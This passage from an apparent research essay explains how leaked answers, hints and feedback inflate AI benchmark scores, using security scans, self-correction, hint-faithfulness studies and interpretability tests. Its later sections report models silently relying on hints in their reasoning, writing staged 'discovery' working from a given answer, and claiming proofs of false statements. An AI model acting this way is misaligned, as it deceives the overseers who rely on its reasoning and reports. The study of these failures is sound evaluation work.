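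Fort came closer to that when he ran the scanner on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings remained after the scanner's own review. His team examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones and reported several previously unknown bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. Nobody could have given the scanner the location of an unknown bug, so even one confirmed discovery is better evidence of unaided search than another rediscovery of the famous flaw. AISLE has since said that its full system has found more than 200 publicly tracked flaws. These discoveries can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many bugs the scan missed or how many of the unexamined findings were wrong.

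### What newer models can do

Mythos is evidence that a strong model in a suitable system can search without being told where to look. It is still unclear how much of its record comes from the model and how much from the money spent on searching. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence up to June, puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting flaws, but its conclusions about finding them are much less certain. In May, serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

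Epoch AI suspects that Mythos's main improvement in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, and expects the same of its successor, Mythos 5. Semgrep's later comparison, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, points in a similar direction. Mythos ranked in the upper half for precision, the share of its reports that were correct, but 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws it found. The ranking is rough because the test covered only one type of flaw and Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method from the others.

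If Epoch AI is right, AISLE's first test left out the part of the job where the newest models have improved most. Eight cheap models could match Mythos on a function already known to be faulty, where a low false alarm rate does not improve a model's score.

### Earlier steps and background

A solver can also receive the results of steps that it would normally have to complete first. In a follow-up to his FreeBSD test, Fort told seven models about the operating system's defences and asked whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. He marked all seven as recognising that two particular defences wouldn't apply, but the question had already given them the facts. These results mostly show that the models could read the prompt and use a stated fact in their reasoning.

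Fort gave the models less help in the next question. He described a practical obstacle that Mythos had overcome and asked how they would deal with it. None proposed Mythos's solution, though several proposed others that Fort found plausible but didn't test. The models did worse from about the point where the prompt stopped supplying intermediate results, so their earlier answers are poor evidence that any of them could have completed the whole sequence.

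Some benchmarks make this kind of help an explicit setting. SciCode, which Tian, Gao and colleagues published in 2024, divides 80 research programming problems into 338 smaller steps. Testers can include or omit scientists' notes on the relevant background, and can have the model build on either its own code for the earlier steps or the reference solutions. Models scored higher with the notes, as one would expect if part of the difficulty is knowing the science. The notes are fair when testing whether a model can program for a scientist who supplies the theory, but they give away part of the answer when testing whether it can do the scientist's job.

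Giving a model the correct earlier steps can make an even larger difference, because errors accumulate. Suppose a problem has four steps, and a model gets each one right 70% of the time when everything before it is correct. If the test replaces the model's earlier work with the reference solution at every step, the model scores 70%. If the model has to rely on its own work and any mistake ruins the result, it solves the whole problem only 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The drop is smaller on real problems, since a model may notice an earlier mistake and fix it. Even so, the 70% score reflects working with an expert who corrects every step, which few users have.

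### Knowing when to stop

Feedback is the least visible kind of partial answer because it may never appear as text about the problem. In a typical self-correction experiment, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and then revises it. In some early experiments, researchers compared each answer with the reference answer and stopped the process as soon as the two matched. The model never saw the reference answer, but this stopping rule kept it from changing a correct answer to a wrong one.

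The effect is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model gets right at first, *r* the chance that a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one, and *d* the chance that it spoils a right answer. After one round of revision, the success rates are:

- with the reference answer deciding when to stop: *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*
- without it: *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

The first rate can never be lower than *a*, however bad the model is at reviewing its work. The second falls below *a* whenever the model spoils more answers than it repairs. If *a* is 75%, *r* is 20% and *d* is 10%, the score rises to 80% with the reference answer and drops to 72.5% without it. The same model, making the same revisions, seems good or bad at self-correction depending on whether the experiment uses the reference answer.

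On multiple-choice questions, a solver that is told when its answer is right can raise its score without reasoning. Suppose it gets 75% right at first on questions with five options, then guesses at random among the options it hasn't tried on the rest. Two guesses per question among the four remaining options will find half of the missing answers on average, which brings the score to 87.5%.

Huang, Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. When they used the reference answer to decide when a model should stop revising, the models of the time scored higher than on their first attempts at reasoning questions. The models' scores generally stayed level or fell when they had to decide for themselves.

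That title is now too strong as a general statement. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar and colleagues trained models specifically to revise their answers, and the models improved without being told which answers were wrong. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues from the same year found that self-correction also works where reliable outside feedback is available, such as from running code or checking a proof in Lean. Such feedback isn't a leak if the solver would also have it on an unsolved problem. Epoch AI similarly attributes Mythos's low number of false alarms to the model's ability to check that a flaw is real by building a working exploit.

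The security tests contain a subtler case, in which the tester knows when to stop. After both of clearbluejar's models missed the FreeBSD flaw in the 50-file scan, the researcher ran Gemma again on the file that contained it, and Gemma found the flaw in 17 out of 17 runs. This is good evidence that its first miss was bad luck. But the researcher knew there was a flaw to find and which file to scan again. Someone searching unfamiliar code would have seen 30 findings and no sign that an important one was missing. They would have had to repeat the scan on all 50 files, getting new false alarms each time.

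Hindsight can make a search look cheap in the same way. Anthropic says the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but notes that it could only tell afterwards which run would succeed. All thousand runs together cost just under $20,000. David and Gervais avoided this problem by fixing the number of attempts in advance and keeping the answer key out of the process until scoring, so every miss was counted.

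## How much a leak raises a score

How far a leak raises a benchmark score depends on how many items it affects and how much it helps with each of them. Let *p* be the solver's unaided score, *q* its aided score, and *f* the share of items that contain the leak. The solver answers the clean items at its unaided rate and the leaked ones at its aided rate, so the reported score *S* is

*S* = (1 − *f*)*p* + *fq*

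Without the leak the solver would have scored *p*. The inflation is therefore *S* − *p*, which simplifies to *f*(*q* − *p*).

Suppose a model can solve 40% of the items on its own and 95% when it has the answer, and 30% of the items leak. The clean items contribute 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 to the score and the leaked ones contribute 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285, so the reported score is 56.5%, which is 16.5 points higher than it would be without the leak. This assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the rest, so the model would have solved 40% of them without help.

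The inflation is the share of questions affected multiplied by the average gain on those questions, so it is small whenever either factor is small. The Hugging Face copies that Han and colleagues studied barely moved the whole score because they affected only 3% of questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, estimates that 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, overlapped with the training data, but it found virtually no effect on the score.

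The aided score also depends on how the prompt presents the answer. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested four models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. The models got 49.2% right with no hint, 73.8% when the prompt stated that most people had chosen the correct option, and 84.9% when it attributed that choice to a subject expert. If 30% of a test's items leaked, the first wording would add about 7 points to the score and the second about 11. The models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, so these figures may not apply to models that reason before answering.

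### Smaller gaps between systems

Leaks also shrink the differences between systems' scores. Suppose two systems have unaided scores of 0.30 and 0.60, half the items leak, and both systems score 0.95 on the leaked items. The weaker system then scores 0.625 overall and the stronger one 0.775. The real gap of 30 points becomes 15 because only the unleaked half of the test still separates them. To detect the smaller gap with the same confidence, a tester would need between three and four times as many items.

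Items that every system gets right don't help compare systems, whether or not a leak is the reason. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the ten best systems on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 of its 500 tasks and all fail another 51, which leaves 164 tasks to rank them by. The study found no sign that the systems did better on older tasks, which might be expected if memorised solutions were the cause.

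A leak that helps every system equally shrinks the gaps between scores but keeps the ranking the same. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared how 47 public models ranked on the original questions of four benchmarks and on reworded versions. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation where half the models got an extra advantage on half the items, the ranking changed noticeably only when that advantage reached about 16 points.

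This is reassuring, but the models are old, from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and rewording a question removes only part of the advantage a model gains from memorising it. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately trained four models on leaked questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, so comparing the two would have revealed only about 6 of the 25 points. Xiao and Cheng partly address this problem by repeating their comparison with newly written questions, which gave a correlation of 0.972.

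Leaks don't always help every system equally, though. If the aided scores differ, the reported gap is (1 − *f*)(*p*₂ − *p*₁) + *f*(*q*₂ − *q*₁), and a large enough second term makes it wider than the real one. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) has a likely example. The working folders for some of its coding tasks contained the project's later history, including the accepted repairs, which an agent could look up. When the researchers removed that history and reran eight models on the 300 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. All the models had the same files, but Opus seems to have gained more from them, perhaps because finding the right repair in a project's history takes some skill. Chance may account for part of the smaller drops, since 2 points is only six tasks.

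### Working backwards from a reported score

A reader usually has the reported score and wants the unaided one. Rearranging the formula gives

*p* = (*S* − *fq*) / (1 − *f*)

The table applies this to a reported score of 0.70, for two possible aided scores:

| Share of items leaked (*f*) | Unaided score if *q* = 0.95 | Unaided score if *q* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
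| 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Every row is consistent with the same published 70%. If an auditor knows only that between 20% and 50% of the items leaked, and *q* is 0.95, then the unaided score is between 0.45 and 0.64, and the range can't be narrowed without more information. Errors in *f* also matter more as the leak grows, because the estimate rests on fewer clean items. The estimate is 0.45 when *f* is 0.50, but it rises to 0.50 if *f* is 5 points lower and falls to 0.39 if *f* is 5 points higher.

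A published figure that looks like *f* may instead be the leaked share of a model's successes. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests, all by an agent based on GPT-4. For 82 of them (32.7%), the bug report or its comments had contained the solution. If the leak helps, leaked items will be more common among the agent's successes than in the whole test. In the first example above, 30% of the items leak, but they supply about half of the correct answers (0.285 out of 0.565).

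Aleithan and colleagues then discarded the leaked successes, along with those that passed only because the tests were weak, which lowered the agent's success rate from 12.5% to 4.0%. Discarding the leaked successes assumes that the agent could not have solved any of those tasks by itself, so 4.0% is better read as a lower bound on its unaided score than as an estimate of it.

Researchers can sometimes bound the inflation without knowing *f*. Opoku and Banahene compared five open models' accuracy on published questions and on fresh rewordings, using two benchmarks, and reported an interval for the difference in each of the ten combinations. None showed a clear advantage for the published wording. The upper end of the interval was about 5 points or less in four cases and up to 21 points in the others. According to their experiment with planted leaks, even that upper end would miss most of what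 a model had memorised.

### Leaked items that are easier or harder than the rest

If the leaked items differ in difficulty from the clean ones, the inflation is *f*(*q* − *p*ₗ), where *p*ₗ is the unaided score on the leaked items. Suppose the model in the first example could have solved 60% of the leaked items unaided, and 40% of the clean ones as before. The reported score is still 0.565, but the unaided score on the whole test is now 0.46, so the leak has added 10.5 points instead of 16.5. A tester who deletes the leaked items will report 0.40, which is 6 points below the unaided score on the whole test.

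This problem affects a common way of estimating inflation. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, subtracted each model's score on apparently clean items from its score on the whole test. For Meta's largest first-generation Llama model, the difference was about 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The difference equals *f*(*q* − *p*) if the two groups of items are equally hard, but otherwise it also includes the effect of their difference in difficulty.

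Leaked and clean items are likely to differ in difficulty. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that easy items tend to be shorter and more formulaic, which makes them more likely to recur online. The bias can also run the other way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's report on GPT-3, warned that a statistical bias in the clean items could exactly cancel out the effect of memorisation. On GPQA, the search agents that Han and colleagues tested did no better on the leaked questions than on the others, but one agent's accuracy on the leaked questions fell once it could no longer reach Hugging Face, which suggests that the leak had helped it.

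Deleting items can also change the kind of task that remains, as it did in Yang and colleagues' audit of bug reports, where mainly short reports were left. Running the same items with and without the leak avoids both problems.

### Fewer options to guess from

A partial answer can raise a score even if the model learns nothing useful about the subject. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *c* of the questions and guesses at random among *n* options on the rest. On average it scores *c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*. With *c* = 0.40 and four options, that is 0.55. If a partial answer rules out two wrong options on every question, the average score rises to 0.70, although the model still knows only 40% of the answers.

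Testers can subtract the effect of random guessing, but models often guess better than chance. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a bank of about 12,000 legal questions with four options each. A model that saw only the options chose correctly 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It got 1,419 questions right in all eight attempts, with the options in a different order each time, so those options must have contained clues to the answer.

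The researchers then kept only the questions that the model had got right in at most half of its attempts. On those, it scored 20.4% when the question was withheld, which is below chance, presumably because they had selected the questions by the model's mistakes. Deleting leaked items can distort the remaining set in this way too. The best way to measure the guessing rate is to show the model the options and the hint from the actual items but withhold the question.

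### One faulty function among 10,000

A hint about location also removes the need to avoid false alarms on sound material. In a program with 10,000 functions, one of them faulty, a detector that always flags the faulty function but also flags 1% of sound ones will raise about 100 false alarms. A programmer who opens one of its reports at random has about a 1% chance of finding the real fault.

The detector scores 100% if a tester gives it only the faulty function, as in the first test in the dispute over Mythos, but so would a program that flagged everything. A detector would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 to produce no more false alarms than real finds in this example.

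The same arithmetic applies whenever the target is rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can tell if the references in scientific papers are genuine. If a realistic 2% of references are bad, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. If half were bad, the same detection and false alarm rates would make about two-thirds of its flags correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer bad references but raises far fewer false alarms, so 9.3% of its flags are correct at the 2% rate.

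Some systems now do much better than the imaginary detector. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran several tools on nine large C and C++ projects or parts of projects. The share of warnings that were false was 93% for RepoAudit, a specialised tool using an older Claude model, 74% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and only 9% (2 of 22 warnings) for Codex with GPT-5.4. On Java projects, the lowest rate was 32%. Codex also judged which warnings were false, including its own, but the researchers checked 621 of its labels by hand and agreed with 94%. The scan can't show how many flaws Codex missed, but it does count the false warnings Codex raised on sound code.

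### Where the formula fails

The formula treats the clean items as unaffected by the leak, which may be untrue when the leak is in the training data. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, on the published wording of 60 out of 120 arithmetic questions. This made it score about 2 points higher on published wording than on fresh rewordings, but the gap was no larger on the 60 leaked questions than on the other 60. In such a case the score on the clean items is already inflated, so deleting the leaked items won't bring the score back to *p*.

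Having the answer in the prompt does not mean that *q* is close to 1. Even when Ravikiran and Vohra's prompt attributed the correct option to an expert, the models chose another option 15% of the time. If the key has no effect on a model's answers, *q* = *p* and the inflation is zero, however many items leak.

If the leaked answer is wrong, *q* can fall below *p*, in which case the leak lowers the score. When the prompt included a claim that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 30.0%. On questions each model had answered correctly without a hint, GPT-5.4 switched to the expert's wrong option 17% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 66% of the time. Comparing two models on items with faulty hints would therefore partly measure how much each defers to experts.

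The formula is most misleading when the leaked answer is wrong and the grader uses the same wrong answer. A model then gets the mark if it copies that answer and loses it if it works out the correct one. The arithmetic still holds, but neither *p* nor *q* measures how often the model is right in this case.

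## Why a convincing explanation does not show that the model found the answer

When a tester discovers that the answer was in the prompt, people often defend the score by pointing to the model's working. They argue that the model derived the answer in valid steps that anyone can check, and that a model that can write such steps can reach the answer on its own.

When the prompt doesn't contain the answer, it is reasonable to take a correct answer as evidence of valid reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) analyses 24 responses that reached a correct answer despite an error in the reasoning. Most of the errors were in side remarks, in approaches that the model later corrected, or in calculations that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two responses lacked a valid argument for the answer. When the model has been given the answer, its reasoning is less often valid, and even valid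 reasoning is weak evidence that it could have solved the problem on its own.

### Two students with the same script

Suppose a teacher asks two students for the prime factors of 8,051, and both hand in this line:

8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Two students are asked to factorise 8,051, and both write 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. The first noticed that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100 and that both of those numbers are squares. The second got the factors from the answer key, then worked out the number halfway between them (90) and its distance from each (7). Their written answers are identical and valid, so a grader could not tell them apart. But the teacher has reason to expect only the first student to factorise the next number without a key.

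A student who doesn't know the answer has to find a derivation, while a student who has been given it only has to complete one with a known end. Finding a derivation usually means trying several approaches that fail, and those attempts don't appear in the written solution.

A valid solution is much weaker evidence of ability when students have the answer key, as some invented numbers show. Suppose half the students in a class can solve such problems. Without the key, 90% of the able students and 5% of the others hand in a valid solution, so a valid solution has about a 95% chance of coming from an able student. With the key, 95% of the able students and 80% of the others hand one in, so that chance falls to 54%, barely above the 50% chance that a student picked at random is able.

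Models can also complete solutions that they can't find on their own. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment on 4,428 competition problems in which a model received the first 80% of the sentences in a human solution. With that help, it solved about 260 problems that it had never solved alone.

A model that already has the answer can also write working that reads like a genuine search. *RAVR* (2025), a training method, gives the model the answer in the prompt and requires an explanation that reads as a "genuine, first-encounter, real-time discovery", with backtracking where necessary.

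### Working written with the solution in view

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Repaired Reasoning*, measured how often a model given the answer key skips difficult steps in its reasoning. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 30 problems from a 2024 American school mathematics competition, with four attempts at each. Without help, it got 86 of 120 attempts right. With a worked solution in the prompt, it got 119 right. Another model then looked for responses that had taken a necessary result from the solution without deriving or checking it. Excluding those responses left 91 correct attempts.

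Of the 119 correct responses, 28 had a gap in the argument. In one response to a problem from the following year, the model writes "But why 56?", doesn't work out where the number comes from, and accepts it because it is in the reference solution.

The 91 remaining responses are close to the unaided 86, which suggests that a careful reader can detect much of the inflation in this case. But the filter can't identify a response in which the model followed the supplied route and justified every step, as the second student did. It also depends on another model's judgement of what counts as borrowed.

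Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, used training to test whether solutions written with the answer key are as good as those written without it. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 mathematics problems, once from the question alone and once with the answer and a request for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only solutions with correct final answers, then trained one copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1% on MATH-500, and the other scored 78.9%. On harder competition problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. The solutions written with the key were much worse for teaching a model to solve problems, even though their final answers were all correct.

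Most of the loss came from the request to reach the answer. When the prompt contained the answer but only a neutral instruction, the loss was about one point. An answer that leaks into a prompt by accident may therefore distort the working less than these results suggest. But a formal problem such as "prove that *x* = 5" is a request to reach a given answer.

### Whether models admit to using a hint

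To test whether a model would mention an answer key if it relied on one, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its written reasoning, often called its chain of thought (CoT), mentions the hint. Most of these studies use wrong hints, because a model that switches to the right answer might have worked it out by itself.

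The method dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues tested models with suggested answers and with worked examples whose correct options formed a pattern. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these features systematically changed the models' answers but that the explanations never mentioned them.

In 2025 Anthropic repeated the experiment on reasoning models, which write long working before they answer. It used six hints:

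- a user's opinion
- an earlier reply attributed to the model itself
- a black square beside the correct option in each worked example
- tags containing an answer
- grading code that contained the expected letter
- a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

Models switched to the hinted option significantly more often than to other options. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

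Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions, with similar but more explicit hints that all pointed to wrong options. Averaged over the hints, answers moved to the hinted option in 20% of runs for the least affected model and 45% for the most affected. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 40% to 90% of those cases, depending on the model. The table gives the results for each hint in words, with the middle column calculated from Young's counts:

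| Hint, always pointing to a wrong option | Answers that moved to it | Of those, reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 54% | 79% |
| Answer that the automatic grader expects | 47% | 78% |
| Opinion of a Stanford professor | 34% | 54% |
| Answer key in tags before the question | 26% | 70% |
| Model's own supposed earlier answer | 11% | 36% |

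A sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to first place in the list, changed only about 3% of answers.

DeepSeek-R1's rate in this study was 75%, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young's more explicit hints may explain part of the difference. The judging method may also contribute, since classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. These percentages are therefore rough, but in every version of the experiment, some models used a hint without mentioning it.

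People who see only the final explanation learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers changed by hints. In 55% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its private reasoning but not in its final explanation.

Anthropic's reports on several later models said that such tests no longer worked well because the models had largely stopped using the hints. The newest replication, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, from July 2026, disputes this. It tested Anthropic's six hints on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed hints. Newer Claude models did so less than older ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still switched to a wrong option marked by the black square on 24% of questions. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow wrong hints and rarely mentioned them.

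The replication also included right hints, which are closer to an ordinary leak. All 30 models acknowledged a right hint less often than a wrong one, with a median gap of 34 points. Part of the gap arose because models had solved the question themselves on the second try, but it was still 19 points after the author removed questions that a model sometimes solved unaided. The size of the gap is uncertain because few questions were suitable for right hints and the companies release only summaries of the newest models' reasoning. Still, its direction suggests that tests with wrong hints overestimate how often a model would mention a leaked key.

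A model that seldom follows hints may still conceal the ones it does follow. Another 2026 test, *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found that GPT-5.5 concealed hints most often among the models tested but was only moderately likely to follow them.

How a hint reaches the model may also matter. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences. Every model was less likely to state that it was tailoring its answer when the information came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The study used preferences rather than correct answers, but a search agent also receives a leaked answer key through a tool.

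Asking models to declare hints doesn't clearly solve the problem. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave several leading models seven kinds of wrong hints. The models switched to the hinted answer in 8% to 46% of trials and mentioned the hint in 36% to 72%, including trials where they ignored it. When Mehta told models to check for hints in questions that had none, 68% of responses seemed to report one. That figure may be too high, because Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint" and could have counted responses that said there were no hints.

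### The wrong-key test

A more direct test is to replace the leaked answer with a false one and see whether the model defends it:

1. Run each item several times with no answer in the prompt, to measure the unaided score.
2. Write a false answer that a quick glance won't rule out, such as the result of a common mistake.
3. Put it where the real answer leaked, in the same wording, and run the items again.
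4. Compare the answers, and read the working for steps that nothing earlier supports.

| Response to the false answer | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The model adopts it and gives working that seems to support it | Its working under the real key is poor evidence, since it also argues for a wrong answer |
| The model adopts it and states that it relied on the key | It depends on the key, but in this case its working reveals that |
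| The model rejects it and gives the right answer | It can resist a false key on this item, and success in step 1 would confirm that it can also solve it unaided |
| The model rejects it but has no answer of its own | It can check an answer here but may not be able to find one |

A tester can also keep the question the same and scramble the evidence, as researchers have done when testing AI agents that study the inner workings of other models.

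Ravikiran and Vohra's wrong expert hints were a simple wrong-key test, but the models replied with a single letter, so there was no working to read. Mathematicians can get working by asking for a proof of a false statement. *BrokenMath* (2025) did this with altered competition problems, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) does it with 87 false statements, made by altering statements from the abstracts of recent research papers. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or says it can't prove it, and fails if it claims to have proved it.

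In May 2026 GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 under 5%. GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, so a model can be good at proving true statements and still claim to prove false ones. The research statements are probably harder to judge than Olympiad problems, which may explain part of the contrast. The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shows how quickly the pass rate can improve.

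Expert graders in *QEDBENCH* (2026) describe such proofs. Several models' proofs of a partly false theorem relied on made-up facts about graphs. On another false statement, the response from OpenAI's o3-deep-research contained all the work needed to refute it but still concluded that it was true.

Readers can sometimes easily see where a model changed its reasoning to fit the answer it was given. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), researchers asked models to reproduce students' wrong answers, and one model correctly reached 18, then changed the calculation for no reason to get the required 36. But readers can't count on finding such a step. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that a misleading passage in graduate economics questions cut accuracy across 38 models from 62% to 49%, while the explanations remained coherent.

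### Proofs that a computer has checked

The argument from valid working is right that a valid proof is valid however its author found it. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) counts a formal proof only if Lean accepts it without errors, it has no unproved gaps, and it contains the original statement word for word. The last condition stops a model from proving something easier. A wrong-key test would also end differently with Lean, which should reject any attempted proof of a false statement, however fluent the explanation.

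A leaked answer therefore casts doubt only on the claim about the model's ability, not on the PutnamBench proofs, which a mathematician can use no matter who supplied the answers. That doubt doesn't arise when a proof solves a previously open problem.

Most of the working that people read has not been checked in this way. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) traces the failure of all eight AI-written proofs in its audit to an assumption that the model introduced without justification. When the working is in ordinary prose, a reader has to find that assumption just to tell whether the working is valid.

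## Tests that ask a model to repeat published expert findings

Most fields of research have no answer key and no program like Lean that can check an argument. If an AI agent proposes a new explanation of how bacteria exchange genes, biologists may need years of laboratory work to find out whether it is right. To get a result sooner, researchers often use *replication-based evaluation*. They pick a question that experts have already answered, let the agent investigate it, and score it on whether it reaches the published conclusion.

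This makes open-ended research almost as easy to grade as an exam, since the grader only has to compare two pieces of text. But the model may give the published conclusion without doing the research, because the testers revealed part of it when they set the task, or because the model remembered it from training or guessed it from what it knows about the field. The experts may also have been wrong, in which case a model that gets the right answer is marked wrong.

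Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found signs of all these problems in their own test, described in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They built an agent for one kind of research, saw that it seemed to do nearly as well as human experts, and then investigated why.

### Explaining a circuit

Their agent works in interpretability, the study of how a trained model produces its output. A language model has many layers of small components. An *attention head* copies information from earlier words to the current position, and an *MLP* transforms the information at a single position. A *circuit* is the set of components that together perform a particular task.

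The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 researchers traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others use that signal to stop later heads from attending to John, and the "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

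Haklay and colleagues collected six published analyses of this kind. From the Mary-and-John circuit they left out one group, eight backup heads for the name movers, so the table lists 18 heads in six groups:

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups | Share in the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name who receives the drink | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
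| Complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Finish an acronym, such as CEO | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Recall the colour of an object in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Recall which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

The last column comes from counting the components in each published group. It matters for the scoring.

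### What the agent and the grader were given

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and studies one component at a time. In each round it reads the latest results, writes several hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. It can see which earlier words a head attends to and which next words the component makes more likely. It can also replace the component's output with the output from a different sentence to see how the model's prediction changes. The agent decides when to stop, then writes a short description of what the component does. Claude then sorts all the components into groups, using only these descriptions and the evidence summarised with them.

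The original researchers had to do much more than this. Haklay and colleagues gave the agent:

- the correct list of components in the circuit
- the position in the sentence at which each component acts
- 20 example sentences for the task
- the first experimental results, for ten sentences

The first two items are partial answers, in the terms used for other tests. Finding the right components is itself a research problem, which the researchers deliberately left out because other programs already attempt it. The positions also help with the grouping because components in the same published group usually act at the same position. The system sorted each position separately, so it could never wrongly join components from different positions.

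Another model, GPT-5, graded each of the agent's explanations by choosing the best match from a closed list of the human explanations for that circuit. A vague explanation can therefore count as correct if it is closer to the right entry than to the others. That is not very demanding when the list has only two entries, as in the task about years. A system that gave every component the description of the largest group would score 67% on that task and 63% on the task about boxes.

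The researchers calculated three scores:

- *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose explanation the grader matched to the published one.
- *Cluster functionality accuracy* applies the same idea to groups. The grader matches the description of each group the system formed, and the score is the average share of the group's components to which the matched explanation belongs.
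- *Component assignment accuracy* doesn't involve the grader. A program pairs the system's groups with the published groups in the most favourable way and counts how many components end up in the right place.

Neither the agent nor a simpler system consistently matched the experts, but both did well enough to look competitive. The simpler system used the same Claude model, but it couldn't run its own experiments and had to interpret a fixed set of experimental results in a single pass. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed, and did no better overall than the simpler system.

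Haklay and colleagues point out that the scores cover only the final explanation, so they can't measure the quality of the research behind it. In one run on a name-mover head, the agent tried new sentences and concluded that the head responds to human names but not to company names. That conclusion is more specific than the published label, but it earns the same mark as a paraphrase of the label. A less flattering explanation is that the first results, plus some knowledge of the field, are already enough to pick the right entry from a short list, so the experiments add nothing. Both could be true. Either way, anyone choosing between these two systems by score would have no reason to prefer the one that does experiments.

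### Remembered answers and informed guesses

The researchers then asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it experimental results or web access. In the answer printed in their paper, Claude lists 16 of the 18 heads in the answer key by layer and head number, with their published roles, and makes two mistaken additions. GPT-5 also recalled the circuit, but less accurately.

Recall by the grader is a separate problem. The agent's explanation of one head begins by identifying it as "Layer 9, Head 9". If the grader can recall the circuit from that number, it can pick the published description with little use of the rest of the explanation.

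The researchers had to ask Claude directly to find out that it recognised the task. In the ordinary test, Claude never mentioned this, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and its answers contained mistakes, so a tester could easily have concluded that it was working from the evidence.

Informed guessing is harder to detect than recall, because the model has no memory of the study to ask about. When given one example sentence and the name of the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude replied every time that it didn't know the published study. Yet it often outlined a mechanism much like the published one, in which some heads link each object to its box, others identify which box the question is about, and later heads retrieve the object.

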